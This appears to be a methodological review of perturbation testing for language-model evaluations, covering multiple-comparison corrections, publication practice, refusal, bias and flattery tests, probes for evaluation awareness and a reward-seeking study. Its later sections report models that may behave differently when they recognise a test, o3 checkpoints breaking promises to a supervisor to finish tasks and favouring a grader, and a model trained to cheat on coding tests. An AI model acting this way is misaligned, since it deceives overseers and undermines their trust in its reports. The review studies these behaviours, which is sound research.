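The more tests a study runs, the more results will be significant by chance. *SudoBench*, which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, reports 270 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and treats each as a separate diagnostic. That is acceptable if readers know the number of tests, but up to 13 or 14 significant results could be false positives.

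The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure, which *LLMAdBench* uses, gives the same protection and finds more real effects. Suppose four perturbations have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and only 0.004 passes. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 and 0.015 pass, and 0.03 fails because it is above 0.05/2. The tester should decide before the run which comparisons belong together.

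#### Average and worst-case scores

When each item has several perturbed versions, the average score estimates how well the model does on a typical version, while a worst-case score shows how far performance can fall. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) found that worst accuracy had the strongest link with how often answers changed between prompt variants.

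Noise also accumulates in worst-case scores. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and rewrites each in seven ways. It labels a problem robust if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points on every rewrite. If a model's true accuracy on a problem is 95% in every version and it gets ten attempts at each, the problem still has a 47% chance of missing the robust label.

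The baseline needs as many runs as the perturbed versions, as with ReCode's worst-case scores. The average is better than the worst case for isolating the effect of a target property, because taking the worst case also selects the version with the most harmful incidental change.

### What to publish

A reader can check for incidental changes only with the actual texts and answers. Summary scores are not enough. A complete release contains:

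| Material | What others can check |
|---|---|
| The specification, with its date | Whether the perturbations stayed within the planned limits |
| The original, control and perturbed text of every item, with a shared identifier | Every difference between versions, character by character |
| The full prompts, the code, the random seeds and any rewriting model's instructions | Changes that enter after the items are finished |
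| Discarded items, with reasons | Whether the selection favoured easier items |
| Raw responses, with the model version, date, sampling settings and token limit | Scoring errors and cut-off answers |
| The scoring code, with library versions, and the hand-marked sample | Whether the scorer treats all versions alike |
| All four paired counts for the perturbed version, the control and the repeated run | Net change, flips and significance |
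| A list of every comparison made | Whether the correction covers them all |

A report should describe its scoring code in as much detail as the rest of the method. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* recommends stating how the program extracts answers, how it decides that two are equivalent, and which library version it uses, because the same library can be run with different settings. Model names can be ambiguous too. Temkit lists the exact identifier for each model and warns that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. If that happens, the raw responses are the only lasting record of what the tested model did.

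Some testers keep their items private to keep them out of training data. They can still publish the code, the paired counts and a random sample of a hundred items in all their versions, and let an outside reviewer run the character-by-character comparison on the rest. Without at least this much, readers cannot check the test, as is the case with Apple's unpublished GSM-NoOp data.

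## Perturbation tests of behaviour that has no single correct answer

An answer key helps the tester find faulty test items as well as score responses. Tests of refusal, bias, flattery and reward-seeking (doing what the model predicts its grader will score highly) often have no answer key. If a model answers one version of a request and refuses another, it may be oversensitive to incidental changes, or it may be responding to a meaningful difference that the tester overlooked.

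A small edit can legitimately change what a model should do:

| Behaviour | Original | Should not change the behaviour | May reasonably change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "How do I open my car without the key?" | "my automobile" | "a car" |
| Flattery | The user says the answer is B | The user says so more firmly | The user gives a valid proof |
| Bias | "A man and a woman came late. Who is careless?" | "arrived late" | "The man had overslept" |
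| Reward-seeking | A coding task that leaves the style open | The same task in other words | The user asks for double quotes |

The specification therefore has to state when the behaviour may change. For flattery, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses two requirements: a model's position should not depend on social pressure and should respond to evidence. A model that never changed its position would get a perfect score on a test of the first requirement alone.

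Reviewers can check the items by deciding how a good assistant should treat each request, without knowing whether they are reading the original or the edited version. Suppose an edit raises refusals from 200 to 260 of 1,000 requests, and reviewers find that it made 40 of the requests more suspicious. If the model answered all 40 before the edit and refused them all afterwards, appropriate caution accounts for four percentage points of the six-point increase.

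Scoring is also harder without an answer key. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. Detecting refusals with a keyword rule instead of a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for flattery. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge scored the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring method. *JudgeSense* showed that a judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its instructions.

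### Paraphrased bias questions

BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, avoids part of the problem because it has an answer key. In one item, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the question is who could not understand the discussion. Nothing in the text settles this, so the correct answer is "can't answer". Other items add a fact that settles the question.

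However, accuracy on the unsettled items does not measure bias. If a model answers 80 of 100 correctly and splits the other 20 evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, its bias score is 0. If 15 of those 20 are stereotyped and 5 are anti-stereotyped, its accuracy is still 80%, but its bias score is (15 − 5)/100, or 0.10.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, paraphrased BBQ's descriptions and the questions of MMLU, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made five controlled types of paraphrase. Annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases of BBQ's gender items for whether they followed the instructions, sounded natural and kept the meaning:

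| Type of paraphrase | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Valid among those the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.1% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| Prepositions | 82.2% | 65.0% | 88.7% |
| Synonyms | 76.7% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| African American English | 71.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% |
| Active or passive voice | 33.4% | 38.5% | 42.6% |

The last column describes an automatic filter that the researchers built to replace the annotators. More than half of the voice changes it accepted were invalid, often because the generator had also changed other words. The filter may do even worse on new data, since the researchers chose its thresholds using the same annotations.

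The annotators hardly agreed about synonyms (Cohen's kappa was 0.16 to 0.23). One paraphrase replaced "missed" with "avoided" in a description of two people who had missed a lot of work. One annotator accepted this and another rejected it. The change matters in a test of stereotypes because "avoided" suggests that the people were at fault.

As a baseline, the same two generators wrote paraphrases with no instructions about the type of change. Averaged over all types, controlled and uncontrolled paraphrases had similarly small effects on the nine tested models. On BBQ, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.8% of its original value. Individual types sometimes had opposite effects. Relative to its original value, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, and both changes were smaller than one percentage point.

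Chataigner and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled paraphrasing hides models' sensitivity to particular types of paraphrase. The evidence is better for BBQ than for MMLU. Of the 45 combinations of model and paraphrase type, 16 had a significant effect on BBQ but only two did on MMLU, about as many as chance would produce. One of those two is a 6% gain for Falcon 7B Instruct, which the paper highlights, but the model's original accuracy was 24.9%, no better than guessing among four options. On BBQ, which has three options, six of the nine models scored between 29% and 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The results for each controlled type also average only two paraphrases per item, while the uncontrolled baseline averages ten, so noise alone would make the controlled results look more extreme.

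The results for the strongest model, Gemma 3 12B, are more informative. It scored 82.5% on the original BBQ items, and every type of change had a significant effect. The most striking effect came from voice changes, which lowered its accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. But voice changes also produced the most invalid paraphrases, so stray synonyms may have contributed. Bias scores, averaged over all the controlled types, moved by at most 0.03 for any model.

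### Probes for evaluation awareness

Safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real-world prompts.

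Test prompts also differ from real prompts in form, as when a benchmark question has four lettered options but a user would write a few loose sentences. Making a test prompt look realistic changes its length, layout and amount of detail as well as its apparent setting. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrites prompts to look more like ordinary use, measures their realism with a probe, and compares the model's behaviour on the original and rewritten prompts. If the probe mainly detects layout, a higher score shows only that the layout has changed.

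Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this possibility on Llama 3.1 8B with four groups of prompts. The standard probe learned from only the two groups that researchers usually compare, exam questions and chat messages, after Devbunova had matched their lengths. A second probe learned from all four. The last two columns show how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

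| Prompts | Setting | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages from users | Ordinary use | Free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format in all four groups. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. The rewriting also introduced an incidental change, because some rewritten questions came with an answer already filled in. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

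The second probe may have succeeded without detecting the setting. All the free-text test prompts came from one dialogue dataset and were shorter than the others, so the probe could have learned to recognise that source. The opening line of a dialogue also might not contain any evidence that the model is being tested. The standard probe's 94.5% is partly justified, since a question with four lettered options is reasonable evidence of a test.

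#### The wording of the test cue

Even when prompts match in format, the researcher still has to choose the words that suggest a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair have the same task and similar style, length and topic. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, went further and kept the task text byte-identical. Noël wrote six introductions that suggest a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then built a separate probe from each of the 36 possible pairs of one test introduction and one ordinary-use introduction.

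Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on which introductions were used, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. Correlations over only four models can easily be extreme, but two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from differences between the models.

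The prompts used to score the probes had the same weakness as the usual training data. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared separated the two groups of prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.595.

Adding items would hardly make such comparisons more reliable, because the models rank differently under different introductions. Noël estimates that about nine combinations are needed if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Corrupted line endings, an incidental change made accidentally, also altered one of the project's results, and Noël then added a check that prompts were byte-identical.

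### Crossing format with setting

These probe results concern what a model represents internally. To test whether it behaves differently, a tester can use a crossed design, in which every format appears with every setting. The tester adds a sentence to each request stating its setting, such as "This request comes from a benchmark" or "This request comes from a customer", and gives both sentences the same number of tokens. Both versions appear in a benchmark layout and in a chat layout.

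Suppose a model refuses this share of 1,000 borderline requests:

| | Described as a test | Described as real use | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | 40% | 37% | 3 points |
| Chat layout | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
| **Effect of the layout** | 12 points | 13 points | |

A tester who compared only the usual pair, a benchmark prompt described as a test and a chat prompt described as real use, would find a 16-point difference and might attribute it to evaluation awareness. In the crossed design, the stated setting accounts for an average of 3.5 points and the layout for 12.5.

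The setting's effect differs by one point between the layouts, but this interaction is the least certain figure. If each refusal rate had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error would be 1.5 points for the setting's average effect and 3 points for the interaction. Using the same requests in all four cells usually reduces these standard errors.

Adding a sentence about a request's origin may affect refusals, whatever origin it names. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of whether popularity claims sway a model's judgement of a text. Some versions say that 80% or 20% of earlier readers preferred an option, and a control with an unspecified cue measures the effect of the added format. The equivalent control for a request's origin might be "This request comes from a file".

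The tester needs to control the amount of detail in the same way as layout. If the realistic prompts mention a user's job and deadline, the tester can include those facts in every version, or add detail as a third factor and write eight versions of each request.

The crossed design doesn't explain why layout matters. A model may refuse more in the benchmark layout because lettered options confuse it, or because it infers from them that it is being tested. In the second case, evaluation awareness accounts for part of the 12.5 points. The 3.5 points measure only the response to an explicit statement, which the model may not believe.

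### A flattery test with a missing comparison

Sometimes one cell of the crossed design cannot exist. The 2025 benchmark SycEval compares objections that a user raises before and after the model answers, and attributes the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that its mildest objections also differ in content. After an answer, the user just says that the model is wrong, but before an answer there is nothing to object to, so the user has to name an alternative.

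Gupta and colleagues added the version missing from SycEval, in which the user objects after the answer and names an alternative. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the one the user had in mind. For Qwen2.5 3B on multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised this rate by 45.7 points. When the user named an answer in both versions, objecting early lowered the rate by 14.3 points. SycEval's comparison changes both the naming and the timing, so it would show a rise of 31.4 points.

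The effect of timing reversed in this way in three of five combinations of model and task. It did not reverse on either task with Qwen3 4B. SycEval's published gap on mathematics questions was only about five points, and it came from other models and included stronger objections, so these results don't show how much of that gap came from naming an answer. Because an early objection must name an answer, no experiment can measure the effect of timing when no answer is named.

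A single rate also doesn't show whether the user was right. When the user named an answer to a multiple-choice question, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3 4B corrected rose from 13.8% to 42.4%, and the share of correct answers that it abandoned fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. The model may still have been deferring, since the user gave no argument, but it didn't give up correct answers more often, which is the usual complaint about flattery. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately.

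### Setting a grader's wishes against a developer's

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because seeking a high score and trying to help usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader rewards, instead of putting this information in the prompt, where the model might recognise it as a test.

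Changing only the belief about the grader would be ambiguous. A model that learns that graders reward double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Their solution is to fine-tune two copies of the model with opposite beliefs:

| | What the grader rewards | What the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Double quotes | Single quotes |
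| Copy 2 | Single quotes | Double quotes |

If copy 1 uses double quotes more often than copy 2, the model sides with the grader. The researchers measure this difference in log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable. A simple additive model shows what the contrast removes. Let b be the model's ordinary preference for double quotes, g the pull of the documents about the grader, and d the pull of those about the developer:

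copy 1: b + g − d

copy 2: b − g + d

difference: 2(g − d)

The ordinary preference b cancels, as does any side effect of fine-tuning that both copies share. But g and d depend on the documents as well as on the model's loyalties. If the documents about the grader are more believable or vivid, g is larger and the model seems to favour the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore matched the two sets of documents in number, length, tone and structure. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how models respond, so that the model had no example to copy. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may still differ in other ways.

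#### Results from o3 and what they leave open

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training. Preferences among the other three changed little, which makes it less likely that the growth came only from later checkpoints absorbing documents better. But the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

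A further experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

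The increase is large, and it also appeared on a task about falsifying records. But the two conditions may not be equally believable. A model probably accepts readily that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but less readily that it wants tasks completed at any cost. Suppose the model gives the grader and the leadership equal weight but doesn't believe the leadership wants completion at any cost. Their wishes then cancel out in the first condition, but only the grader's wish for honesty counts in the second, so the model breaks fewer promises there even though it doesn't favour the grader. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

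Højmark and colleagues argue that flaws in the documents cannot explain a change between the checkpoints, because both are given the same documents. This assumes that the flaws affect both checkpoints equally, but a later checkpoint might be more sceptical of an implausible claim. This objection applies less to the coding results, because the leadership has no well-known position on quotation marks.

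The researchers also tested the method on models that they knew had learned to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of four evaluations a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. On short Python tasks, a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

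The contrast uses only two of the four combinations of what the grader wants and what the developer's leadership wants, the two in which they disagree. Adding copies in which both want honesty, or both want completion, would let the tester change what the grader wants without changing what the leadership wants. If the late checkpoint still kept most of its promises when both wanted honesty, and broke them when only the grader's wish changed, the disbelieved claim about leadership could not explain the difference, because neither condition would include it. For the coding experiments, the extra copies would raise the number of fine-tuned models from 36 to 72 per checkpoint.
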